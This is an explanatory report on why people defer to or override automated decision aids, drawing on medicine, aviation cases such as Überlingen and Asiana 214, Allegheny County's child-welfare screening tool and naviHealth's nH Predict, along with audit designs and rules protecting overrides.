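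### From judgments to conduct at work

All these vignettes measure how people judge a doctor who has already made a decision. Whether doctors act on those judgments depends on what they expect jurors to do, and few doctors are likely to have read the research. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that malpractice norms reach doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. They don't think doctors mechanically follow the likely views of jurors.

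The mock jurors also had an easier task than real ones, because they read a short summary alone, without hearing experts for each side or deliberating. Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, although Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. Every vignette also describes an injured patient. In practice, most decisions to override an AI probably harm no one, and a doctor who has made hundreds of them without trouble may stop thinking about lawsuits.

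The interviews record what doctors fear, but a doctor who talks about liability may still override an AI whenever she thinks it is wrong. Stroud's participants were responding to hypothetical cases and were generally optimistic about AI. They also raised many concerns besides liability, such as unreliable tools and extra paperwork. Both sets of interviews took place in 2022, when most of these doctors had little or no experience with the kind of tool they were discussing.

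Better evidence would come from hospitals that change one rule at a time. For example, a hospital group could start storing AI results in patients' files at randomly chosen sites before the others. If doctors at those sites began to follow more of the AI's incorrect advice, while the readings they made before seeing it stayed the same, self-protection would be a likely explanation.

### Recording reasons in both directions

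Sokol, whose article Sánchez cites, recommends that doctors be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation by something other than the fact that the AI made it, and that they record the justification. Many systems might ask for a reason only when a doctor overrides the advice, which makes agreeing quicker even when she is certain the AI is wrong. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the extra effort is a cost of every override. Requiring a reason for acceptance too would remove the difference in effort.

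It would not remove the difference in blame. Even with a careful written reason, the doctor would still have rejected a correct warning, and the patient's lawyer could read her reason aloud. The reason might persuade jurors that she was careful, as the second reading did in the 2026 study, or it might show that she considered the danger and got it wrong. No experiment described here tested either effect.

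Recording doctors' reasons for overriding the AI would help a hospital interpret how often they do so. Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a possible safety indicator, but warns that a rate near zero could mean that doctors accept recommendations uncritically, the system is accurate, the cases are easy or the workflow gives doctors no chance to disagree. A high rate could mean that doctors are tired of alerts. If a doctor notes that she overrode the AI because a patient's leukaemia explained an abnormal result, reviewers can check whether she was right and, if so, whether the AI is making the same mistake with other patients.

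Doctors may also write whatever is easiest. A note such as "agree with AI, clinically appropriate" gives a reason, but doesn't show that the doctor checked anything. Writing a reason for every alert would take a lot of time on a busy ward, and doctors are likely to give the task less thought as it becomes routine. A hospital could reduce the burden by asking for reasons only in high-stakes cases and in a random sample of the rest, as long as the sample includes acceptances as well as overrides.

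It also matters when a doctor writes down her reasons. If she does so after seeing the recommendation, she may, like the nurse whose manager favours alerts, only repeat what her hospital wants to hear. She could instead record her own assessment first, then look at the AI's advice and explain why she did or didn't change her mind. Reviewers could then see when she gave up a correct assessment to follow the AI, which the final decision in the chart doesn't show. But committing early could also make her cling to her first opinion when the AI is right.

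## Flight procedures, alerts and airline automation policy

Airline pilots may well have to explain why they departed from a standard operating procedure, but rarely why they followed one. A procedure sets out who does each task, when and in what order, so that two pilots who have never met can fly safely together. It also makes their conduct easy to judge afterwards. Pilots who departed from the procedure can't defend themselves by pointing to the manual, so they need a reason that will satisfy someone who already knows how the flight ended.

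Degani and Wiener (1994), in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, drew on cockpit observations, incident reports and interviews with pilots and airline managers. They point out that people judge a departure from procedure in an emergency by its result. A pilot who breaks the rules and saves the aircraft is a hero, but if she fails, her employer can charge her with deviating from basic procedures, even if her decision was just as sensible.

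They also found that some pilots changed how they flew to suit an evaluator. One airline's management had told some crews that they could choose between many levels of automation. But some of its check airmen, the senior pilots who assess others, still graded by an older philosophy that pilots summed up as "we bought it, you use it". Many pilots said they regularly used semi-automatic modes during descent, but relied on fuller automation when a check airman was aboard. One captain, who didn't want a long discussion, said, "If that's what he is looking for, I'll give it to him."

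A policy on when to use an autopilot recommends a choice, whereas the autopilot itself acts and so is not strictly a decision aid. These pilots followed the policy only while someone was grading them, then went back to their usual modes. A belief that fuller automation was better can't explain that return. This is close to a pure case of the acceptability heuristic, although the evidence is what pilots told interviewers, and nobody counted how many did this or showed that the descents became less safe.

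Pilots may not follow a procedure when there is no evaluator in the cockpit. Another airline tried to make its Boeing 737 pilots use a single descent method, but they didn't comply, and the airline quietly dropped the project.

### Blame for complying and blame for departing

Following the manual doesn't always protect a crew from blame. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes a "double bind" for people in situations that a procedure's designers didn't foresee. When the result is bad, others can blame them for being inflexible if they followed the procedure, or for deviating if they adapted it.

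Dekker's example is the Swissair jet that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The pilots noticed a burning smell and then smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early, so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off deciding about fuel. The fire spread, the crew lost control, and all 229 people on board died. But if the captain had skipped the checklists and then crashed while trying to land a heavy aircraft, he would have looked reckless.

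The checklists probably did not cause these deaths. Canadian investigators concluded that the fire spread too fast for the crew to have landed safely at Halifax, even if they had known from the start how bad it would become. No one knows whether the captain was worried about blame, and he may have thought that the checklists were the best way to deal with smoke.

Dekker argues that threats of punishment make the double bind worse, because people then demand more evidence before they adapt, and collecting it takes time. McLaughlin and Spiess's reasoning about thresholds shows how long the delay could be. Suppose that needlessly abandoning a checklist does 1 unit of harm and wrongly sticking to it does 4. A pilot should then abandon it once she thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that it no longer fits the emergency. If she expects blame for a needless departure, and counts that blame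 as 5 more units of harm, she waits until the chance exceeds 60 percent. If her estimate starts at 10 percent and rises by 10 points a minute, she waits five minutes instead of one.

Fear of looking inflexible would bring her threshold back down, so the overall effect depends on which accusation she fears more. Dekker would prefer airlines to find out why practice differs from procedure, and to train pilots to judge when adapting is safe. For instance, an airline could teach crews which tasks to drop first when they have too many. But he concedes that researchers know little about how to teach this judgment.

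### Two crews and one controller

In some situations, pilots should follow an aid even when they disagree with it. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. According to the aviation news site 50 Sky Shades, TCAS gives a general warning when it calculates that two aircraft may collide, then a more urgent "resolution advisory" to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft communicate so that one crew can climb while the other descends. Crews train to respond within a few seconds.

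On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. One of the Russian pilots pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

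German investigators listed the Russian crew's descent among the immediate causes, but also criticised the rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian aircraft's operations manual described controllers' instructions as central to avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The crew could therefore have defended following either the controller or TCAS.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who work in flight operations, the only exception is a greater danger to the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall. A crew that follows the controller instead of TCAS now has to justify that decision.

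The two crews need to choose opposite directions, so this rule makes sense even if TCAS is no better than the pilots at deciding whether to climb or descend. At Überlingen, the Russian crew could have descended safely if the cargo plane had climbed. Suppose each crew independently follows its advisory 90 percent of the time and does the reverse otherwise. In 18 percent of encounters, one crew will comply while the other does the reverse, so both aircraft will go the same way and the first crew's compliance will be dangerous.

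### How often pilots comply

Pilots do not reliably follow resolution advisories, despite clear rules. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski report a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that used radar data covering nine million flight hours. They classified only 38 percent of advisories as followed. In 58 percent of cases, pilots ignored the advisory or flew the opposite way. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of controllers and pilots call these results alarming but in line with earlier studies.

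Some pilots were probably slow rather than unwilling. According to FlightGlobal, the researchers measured the 38 percent figure eight seconds after the advisory. Compliance was much better after 12 seconds, although crews still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. For instructions to climb or descend, correct responses never exceeded 30 percent, however long the advisory lasted. About half of the pilots responding to these instructions didn't climb or descend fast enough, even though the researchers allowed a generous margin.

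Pilots' own reports suggest much better compliance. *TCAS RA Survey*, which summarises a survey covering the five years to 2017, reports that about 15 percent of pilots who had received an advisory had been in an event where the crew didn't follow one. The analysts estimated that crews failed to follow about 11 percent of advisories. Both figures may be too low, because pilots may not realise that they responded too slowly or in the wrong direction, and those who deliberately ignored an advisory may not want to admit it.

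In the survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, the most common explanation for not following a TCAS resolution advisory (RA) was that the crew could see the other aircraft. *TCAS RA Not Followed* attributes 45 percent of cases to this. A pilot who can see the traffic may feel that she has better information than TCAS, but she may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Even if it is the right one, she can't see what instruction its crew has received.

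These figures fit poorly with the social contingency model. Pilots know that regulators and airlines want them to follow advisories, and they have an easy defence if they comply, yet many don't. Perhaps they have only a few seconds and no time to think about blame, or perhaps surprise makes them fly badly. The data can't show which explanation is right. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the researchers did not examine the reasons for non-compliance, and Eurocontrol also acknowledges that its study was not well suited to showing whether safety suffered.

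Airbus has automated the response to collision-avoidance advisories, partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. Airbus says the autopilot and the cockpit's guidance display help crews fly the advisory. If the autopilot carries out the manoeuvre by default, the aircraft will follow the advisory unless a pilot intervenes, so even a pilot who freezes will comply.

### Asiana flight 214

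The reasons for obeying collision alerts do not justify using automation whenever possible. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall while landing in clear weather at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the Boeing 777, with an instructor beside him. The signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so he had to fly a visual approach.

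The pilot came in too high and selected an autopilot mode he thought would help him descend. Instead, the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the thrust levers, which put the automatic throttle into a mode where it no longer controlled speed. He believed the throttle would still stop the aircraft from flying too slowly. At 90 feet above the ground, the speed was 110 knots, against a target of 137.

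In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised Asiana's policy, which emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on regular flights. The investigators thought that if the pilot had flown the 777 by hand more often in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. Asiana's pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet, according to slides from the NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation.

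The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the crash to the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring and a late decision to abandon the landing. The contributing factors include complex automation that Boeing and Asiana had explained badly, inadequate training in visual approaches, and fatigue. The investigators treated Asiana's automation policy as a weakness to fix but did not list it as a cause, so concluding that it caused the crash goes beyond their findings.

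The pilot's reliance on the throttle doesn't look like defensive deference either, since he misunderstood what it would do. Accountability affected him in other ways. Rosenkrans (2015) reports in *Lasting Impact* that the pilot feared failing his training flight, or being reported to his supervisors, if the lights beside the runway showed that he was well below the correct path. He was also reluctant to refuse the approach. According to CBS News, he explained that other pilots were landing visually, so he "could not say he could not do the visual approach".

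The trainee hesitated to start a go-around, in which a crew breaks off the landing and climbs away, for a similar reason. In an interview with investigators quoted by KQED, he said that in Korean culture the more senior person makes this decision, and that his instructor had the authority. Rosenkrans reports that each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting the go-around. The investigators thought inconsistent company policies might have caused this confusion, and such policies could make a junior pilot hesitate in any country. The trainee seems to have deferred more to his instructor and to what other pilots were doing than to a machine he knew was wrong.

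A policy that favours automation can also do damage gradually. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on because nobody will question it gets less practice flying by hand. After some years, the autopilot may fly better than she does, and her loss of skill will then justify deference that began as self-protection. The South China Morning Post's *Asiana pilot 'very concerned' ahead of fatal crash landing at San Francisco* reports that a former Asiana 777 captain found it "extremely difficult" to get pilots to fly visual approaches. A loss of practice or confidence could explain their reluctance, but they may have had other reasons.

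In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to Asiana's chief executive, the NTSB asked the airline to make its pilots less dependent on automation by having them fly manually more often, both in training and on regular flights. It also asked that pilots adhere more strictly to the procedures for changing autopilot settings and announcing the changes. The pilot had not announced the mode he selected, and his instructor, who was probably busy with the flaps, didn't notice it.

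In January 2013, before the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration had similarly issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when conditions were suitable. Its 2022 guidance on flight path management also recommends that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise it on regular flights.

### Refusing an automated checklist

Sometimes a crew has no procedure to depart from. Degani and Wiener recount how a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic systems before its crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. When the captain asked for the procedure for controlling the aircraft, the flight engineer answered, "There is none." With no procedure that anyone could accuse them of breaking, the crew improvised, and well over half of the passengers survived.

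In November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged the wing and many of the aircraft's systems. The aircraft's computer displayed a long series of faults and checklists, which the pilots worked through for about 50 minutes. The pilots later said they had decided not to follow a checklist instruction to transfer fuel from the intact wing towards the leaking one.

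The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the engine failure to a badly manufactured oil pipe. In its 2013 report, it credited the crew with managing the situation and returning safely after completing the required actions, and it did not blame them for omitting the fuel transfer. It was judging their handling of the emergency as a whole, and did not rule that they were right to reject that instruction. Degani and Wiener's remark about heroes suggests that investigators might have been more critical of the refusal if the aircraft had crashed.

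Senior check captains were in the cockpit that day, and one purpose of the flight was to assess the captain. The crew still deviated from the automation, unlike the pilots in Degani and Wiener's interviews, who followed it just to please an assessor. The check captains took part in the discussion and could see the evidence of damage themselves, which may have made the crew's decision easier to justify. An evaluator who reads only the computer's log a month later might be harder to convince.

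### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports can make deviations from procedure look more dangerous than they are. Degani and Wiener cite a study by Lautman and Gallimore of 93 accidents between 1977 and 1984 in which the aircraft was destroyed. The most common crew-related factor was pilots deviating from basic procedures, which happened in 33 percent of the accidents. This finding would give no reason to think that deviation was dangerous if pilots deviated just as often on flights that ended safely. Dekker argues that they may well do so, and that looking only at accidents therefore proves little.

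Evidence of excessive deference has the same problem. Investigators study flights where reliance on automation ended badly, not the far larger number where it did no harm. They also rarely examine cases where a pilot prevented an accident by overriding the system, because there may be nothing to investigate. A few well-documented crashes therefore can't show how often accountability makes pilots defer, or whether it prevents more accidents than it causes.

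Motives are even harder to establish. A cockpit recording, like a patient's chart, usually shows what someone did but not why. Surviving pilots can describe their reasons, but because they are answering to investigators, employers and sometimes courts, they may give a better defence of their decision than they had at the time. Tetlock would call this defensive bolstering.

Simulator experiments such as *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) avoid the bias of studying only crashes, but they can't reproduce the consequences of a real crash. Airlines could learn more from ordinary flight data, for example by comparing the same pilots' use of automation with and without a check airman aboard, on similar routes and in similar weather. This would show whether the behaviour that pilots described to Degani and Wiener is common, and whether it makes their flying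 better or worse.

### When deference should be compulsory

Requiring people to follow an aid makes most sense when they have little time, the aid is reliable, others are coordinating their actions with it, and they have no better information of their own. Collision advisories usually meet all four conditions, but the fuel-transfer checklist on Qantas 32 and Beebe's sepsis alert did not.

| Condition | Collision advisory | Qantas fuel transfer | Beebe's sepsis alert |
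|---|---|---|---|
| Little time | Yes, a few seconds | No, the crew had time to discuss it | No, she could have consulted a physician |
| Reliable aid | Yes, in most encounters | Doubtful after the damage | Doubtful for a patient with leukaemia |
| Coordinated action by others | Yes, the other crew receives a matching instruction | No | Little, since the blood test could wait for a decision |
| No better human information | Usually | No, the crew knew about the leak | No, she knew about the leukaemia |

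Lack of time does not by itself justify requiring operators to follow an automated system. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, but their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. A rule requiring them to trust the system would have made the problem worse. Cummings argues that full automation often works best for rigid tasks where failure is unlikely, but not for decisions in changing conditions that a computer can't fully predict.

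The need to coordinate can justify obedience even when an individual's judgment is good. Two excellent pilots can collide if each chooses a direction alone. By contrast, an unnecessary blood test ordered by a nurse does not usually keep a colleague's action from becoming dangerous. Some hospital tasks, such as resuscitation, do depend on coordination, and a shared protocol may be worth following even if one team member would have preferred to do the steps in a different order.

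The condition about information also explains why the collision rule needs exceptions. A pilot who knows that descending will take her into a mountain should not follow an advisory to descend. ICAO's exception for greater dangers lets her depart from the advisory without having to argue afterwards that the rule was wrong. Rules for other aids could likewise name the facts that justify an override, such as a medical condition the system doesn't take into account, so that staff know in advance which reasons their evaluators will accept.

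## Workplaces where overriding the system needs a defence

The rules already allow a pilot to ignore a collision advisory to avoid a mountain. Staff in welfare offices, hospitals and insurance companies often have no such exception to cite, so they have to justify an override themselves. Their organisation can make following the system the easier choice without ordering them to follow it.

A workplace may require an employee to get a supervisor's approval or give a written reason for each override. Both take time, and asking for approval also reveals that she disagrees with the system, whereas she can accept a recommendation without telling anyone. Either rule therefore discourages overrides, even if nobody would punish her for being wrong.

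When overrides are limited, each one leaves fewer for other cases. Suppose a supervisor thinks that 30 of this month's 100 flagged families don't need an investigation, but expects management to object if she makes more than 20 overrides. She will save her overrides for the 20 families she is surest about and send investigators to the other 10. If she doesn't know the limit, she may stop well before 20.

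Audits that check only overrides also encourage workers to follow the system, because they catch mistaken overrides but not mistaken acceptances. The threat of discipline, which Beebe feared, gives workers a stronger reason to avoid being caught, even if managers never discipline anyone.

### Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a risk score to screen reports of child abuse and neglect since August 2016. When someone phones the hotline, a call screener takes the details, looks up the family's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses hundreds of pieces of administrative data to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the child will later be removed from home. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

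The highest scores trigger what the county has called a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor can still decide against investigating. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the software defaults to "investigate" for high-risk cases and to "don't investigate" when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. The county says supervisors regularly override these defaults.

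Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors over about 37 hours. Several staff thought they should avoid disagreeing with the score "too often". They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the mandatory screen-ins. They didn't know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but felt they had exceeded it in some months.

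Some of the workers said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgment. One described cases where the family's history produced a high score but the allegation was minor and nothing suggested danger. The screener would ask whether the case really had to go forward, and the two would talk it through, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Here workers describe defensive deference in their own words, which is better evidence of motive than a chart or an override count. But the evidence comes from only 13 people in one office, and the researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

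Supervisors who overrode a mandatory screen-in also had to explain why in writing. The tool's designers wanted this to make people stop and reflect. Workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When someone did reply, it was usually to explain why the score had been right, and some workers stopped giving feedback. Workers also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had.

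Supervisors also had to consider the caseworkers, who must investigate every case a supervisor sends them and don't see the score. One supervisor said caseworkers had complained about high-risk cases that she had sent them under pressure from above. While the researchers watched, she decided not to investigate a case with a score of 13, partly to spare the caseworkers. She seems to have followed the tool on the cases that management counted and considered her colleagues on the rest.

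Workers distrusted scores for several reasons. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. In another case, workers thought the score was high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Some disagreements were about the goal rather than the facts, because the tool predicts outcomes over two years, while the workers cared most about whether a child was safe now. A supervisor who investigates a family only because its long-term risk is high may be acting against her own judgment and still be doing what her employer reasonably wants.

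### What staff did when the score was wrong

A software fault let researchers check how staff responded to mistaken scores. The tool read parts of some families' records as zero, so the score staff saw differed from the one it should have calculated. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff decided up to December 2017. Their data cover 11,802 reports, including some from before the tool was introduced.

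| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases, before and after the tool | About 45% |
| Cases that deserved a mandatory flag, before the tool | 58% |
| Cases that deserved a mandatory flag, after the tool | 71% |
| Cases shown with a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Cases shown with a mandatory flag by mistake | 57% |

Staff decided against investigating about a third of all flagged cases, even though each of these decisions needed a supervisor's approval. The share rose to 43 percent when the flag was a mistake. Staff may have been right to follow some of the other mistaken flags, because a case can deserve an investigation even if it shouldn't have received a mandatory flag. The recalculated score used to identify mistakes is also only a prediction.

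The screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second. The screeners had therefore picked out families who were more likely to need help, which caution alone would not explain.

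When the score was too high, staff adjusted little except in the highest range. Fear of blame could explain this difference, because investigating a family with a moderate score needs no special approval, while staff will face hard questions if a child is hurt after they decide not to investigate. A simpler explanation is that a score that was too low may have been easier to spot, because the fault often removed information that staff could still see in the county's records.

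The rise from 58 to 71 percent can't be attributed to defensive deference either, because the tool gave staff new information at the same time as Allegheny County made it harder to reject a high score. In Kentucky, by contrast, bail judges had risk scores before they received recommendations, which allowed Albright to separate the two effects.

The two studies are compatible, because staff can reject many bad scores and still feel pressure to accept others. They also describe different periods. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff may have caught errors partly because they had learned to make these decisions without a score. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, about five years after the tool's launch, four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without it.

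Their overrides may also have made the process fairer. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that Allegheny's workers reduced the racial disparities that the tool alone would have produced. One worker, for example, gave no weight to a prison sentence from ten years earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly widen or narrow disparities, but they compared decisions before and after its launch, rather than the workers' decisions with those the tool alone would have made.

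Child-protection staff may still do better with a score than without one. In Grimon and Mills's field experiment, *Better Together* (2025), hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent when workers had an algorithm's support. Those workers used a different tool and could combine it with what they knew. The result supports giving staff a score, but it doesn't show that they should be pressured to agree with it.

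### naviHealth and the length of nursing-home stays

An organisation can also set a target for how closely results should match the system's predictions, as journalists say naviHealth did. The company manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to government health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought it in 2020. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need, including how long they will stay in a nursing home.

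Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers told clinical employees to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* says that STAT attributed this goal to internal documents. STAT wrote in a summary of its investigation, on the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* page, that employees had to follow the predictions almost exactly or risk losing their jobs. Employees also told the reporters they thought the technology was taking over their medical judgment, even when a patient obviously still needed rehabilitation.

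A target of 1 percent leaves staff little room to exceed the predictions. If 100 patients have an average predicted stay of 17 days, their predicted stays total 1,700 days, and staff can exceed that total by 17 days. Two patients who each need another week use 14 of those days. A third takes the group over the limit unless someone else leaves earlier than predicted. Because the reported target applied overall, an employee could still make an exception for one patient, but she or a colleague would have to make up for it with another patient.

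STAT's best-known case involved a different insurer. According to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, an algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. The close timing doesn't show whether anyone at the insurer disagreed with the prediction but followed it out of fear.

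UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides who gets care. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, who told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

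Former patients and the families of patients who had died sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed their claims of negligence, unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and unfair practices, as Bloomberg Government reported in *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025). He let their breach-of-contract claims proceed. The plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that the company used artificial intelligence instead.

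The patients' lawyers may soon learn more about what employees stood to lose. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who recommended care. The documents go back to November 2017, which is before the company says it started using nH Predict, so the lawyers can look for changes in how it rewarded its staff. The court refused to order the release of every naviHealth employee's disciplinary record.

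The same order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because the company introduced both together, we can't tell from the increase how much the algorithm contributed. The court said whether nH Predict determines coverage was a question for later in the case, and it made no finding that employees had followed the tool against their judgment.

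On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over rates that a company has filed with a regulator. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied nearly all the allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified the case as a class action. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients' lawyers until 14 October to name their experts.

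The remaining claims concern who or what made the decisions, so even a verdict for the patients might leave the employees' motives unclear. To establish defensive deference, one would also need to show that coordinators thought patients should stay longer and gave way because of the target. Useful evidence would include notes they made before they saw the prediction and messages in which they asked for more days.

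### Why few overrides can mean many things

Staff in some public agencies rarely override the system. Poland used to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, highlighted figures showing that clerks changed the computer's choice of category in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. The Eticas Foundation, which audited the system from outside, reported that officers kept the computer's risk level about 95 percent of the time.

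Low override rates do not prove that human review is a formality, although people often cite them as proof. The rates would also be low if the system usually recommended what staff would have done anyway. They also depend on which overrides the rules allow. Spanish officers could reportedly raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought it was too high would be counted as agreeing.

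Workload may also explain why staff defer to a system. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), 16 of 20 child-welfare participants said that constraints such as high caseloads and lack of time kept them from using algorithms as intended. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) write in *Computer Says No* that employers often expect staff to decide faster with a system's help. The staff remain responsible for the decisions, although they usually had no say in whether to introduce the system. An employee with two minutes per case may accept a recommendation because she has no time to find out whether it is wrong.

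The table shows how a researcher could tell these reasons apart. It assumes that staff record a judgment before they see the recommendation.

| Main reason for few overrides | First judgment | What should produce more overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | Usually matches the recommendation | Recommendations that fit the cases less well |
| Trust in the system | Often differs, but the person changes her mind | Evidence that the system makes more mistakes than she thought |
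| Workload | Hasty, or close to a guess | More time for each case |
| Fear of blame | Often differs, and privately she still believes it | An end to reviews that single out overrides |

Several of these reasons usually apply at once, even to the same person. Someone who expects to accept every recommendation may also stop forming a first judgment, and their fear can then look like trust or lack of time.

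Override rates can miss disagreement when staff can influence the system's inputs. One worker in Allegheny County said she didn't want "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them, in case they pushed the score up unfairly. If the score then comes out where she thinks it should be, she has nothing to override. The county had told staff little about how the tool worked, to stop them from manipulating it. They experimented anyway, for instance by leaving out a relative and running the score again.

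A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in courts and newsrooms where managers praised new algorithms while employees avoided them as much as they could. Frequent overriding doesn't show skill either, as the bail judges demonstrated. The fault in Allegheny's software was more informative than any override rate because it showed which recommendations staff rejected.

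### Rules that protect an override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. These duties don't apply yet, so they haven't been tested in practice.

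Allegheny's supervisors could already override the score whenever they liked, and some still felt they shouldn't. Article 14 gives a person the power to override but doesn't cover how her manager may respond. "Authority" and "support" could be read to include protection from reprisals, but an employer could also meet the requirement by providing a training course and an override button.

The Right to Override Act, a stalled American bill, would ban reprisals for overrides, but it covers only health professionals and would do little for a call screener in a welfare office. Nurses might still need a physician's approval to override an alert, and a manager could still quietly favour staff who cause less trouble. A nurse who suspects such favouritism may keep following alerts.

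Employees' representatives can also negotiate before an employer introduces a system. Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, on guidelines for employers and works councils, the bodies that staff elect to represent them. A prototype digital tool called Vera helps both groups map who is responsible for introducing, using and evaluating a system. This can show, for example, that a clerk will be held responsible for decisions she has no time to check. The guidelines are practical advice, and the researchers don't present them as a tested way to make staff more willing to override a system.

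Changing how decisions are audited would address the imbalance more directly. Suppose staff accept 900 recommendations and override 100, and one in ten decisions in each group is wrong. An auditor who reviews every override finds ten mistakes and misses the other 90. If she reviews 50 overrides and 50 acceptances, she can expect five mistakes in each, and will see that staff are wrong as often when they follow the system as when they override it. Hiding the recommendation from her at first would help, since she may otherwise be lenient with anyone who followed it.

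Allegheny County already has much of the information for such an audit. When staff follow a high score, an investigator visits the family and reports the findings. After the tool's launch, 56 percent of all investigations ended without the county accepting the family for services, compared with 63 percent before. Some of those visits were worthwhile, but reviewers could pick a random sample and check whether the call screener had doubted the score. Mistaken overrides are harder to find because nobody visits the family, and the county may learn of one only when someone reports the child again.

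The county could test this in the monthly meetings by randomly assigning some teams to discuss equal numbers of overrides and acceptances, and leaving the other teams' meetings as they are. If the first group then rejected more mistaken scores but no more correct ones, the old meetings had probably been discouraging useful overrides. If it rejected more of both, staff would feel freer to disagree with the tool but would be no better at recognising its mistakes.
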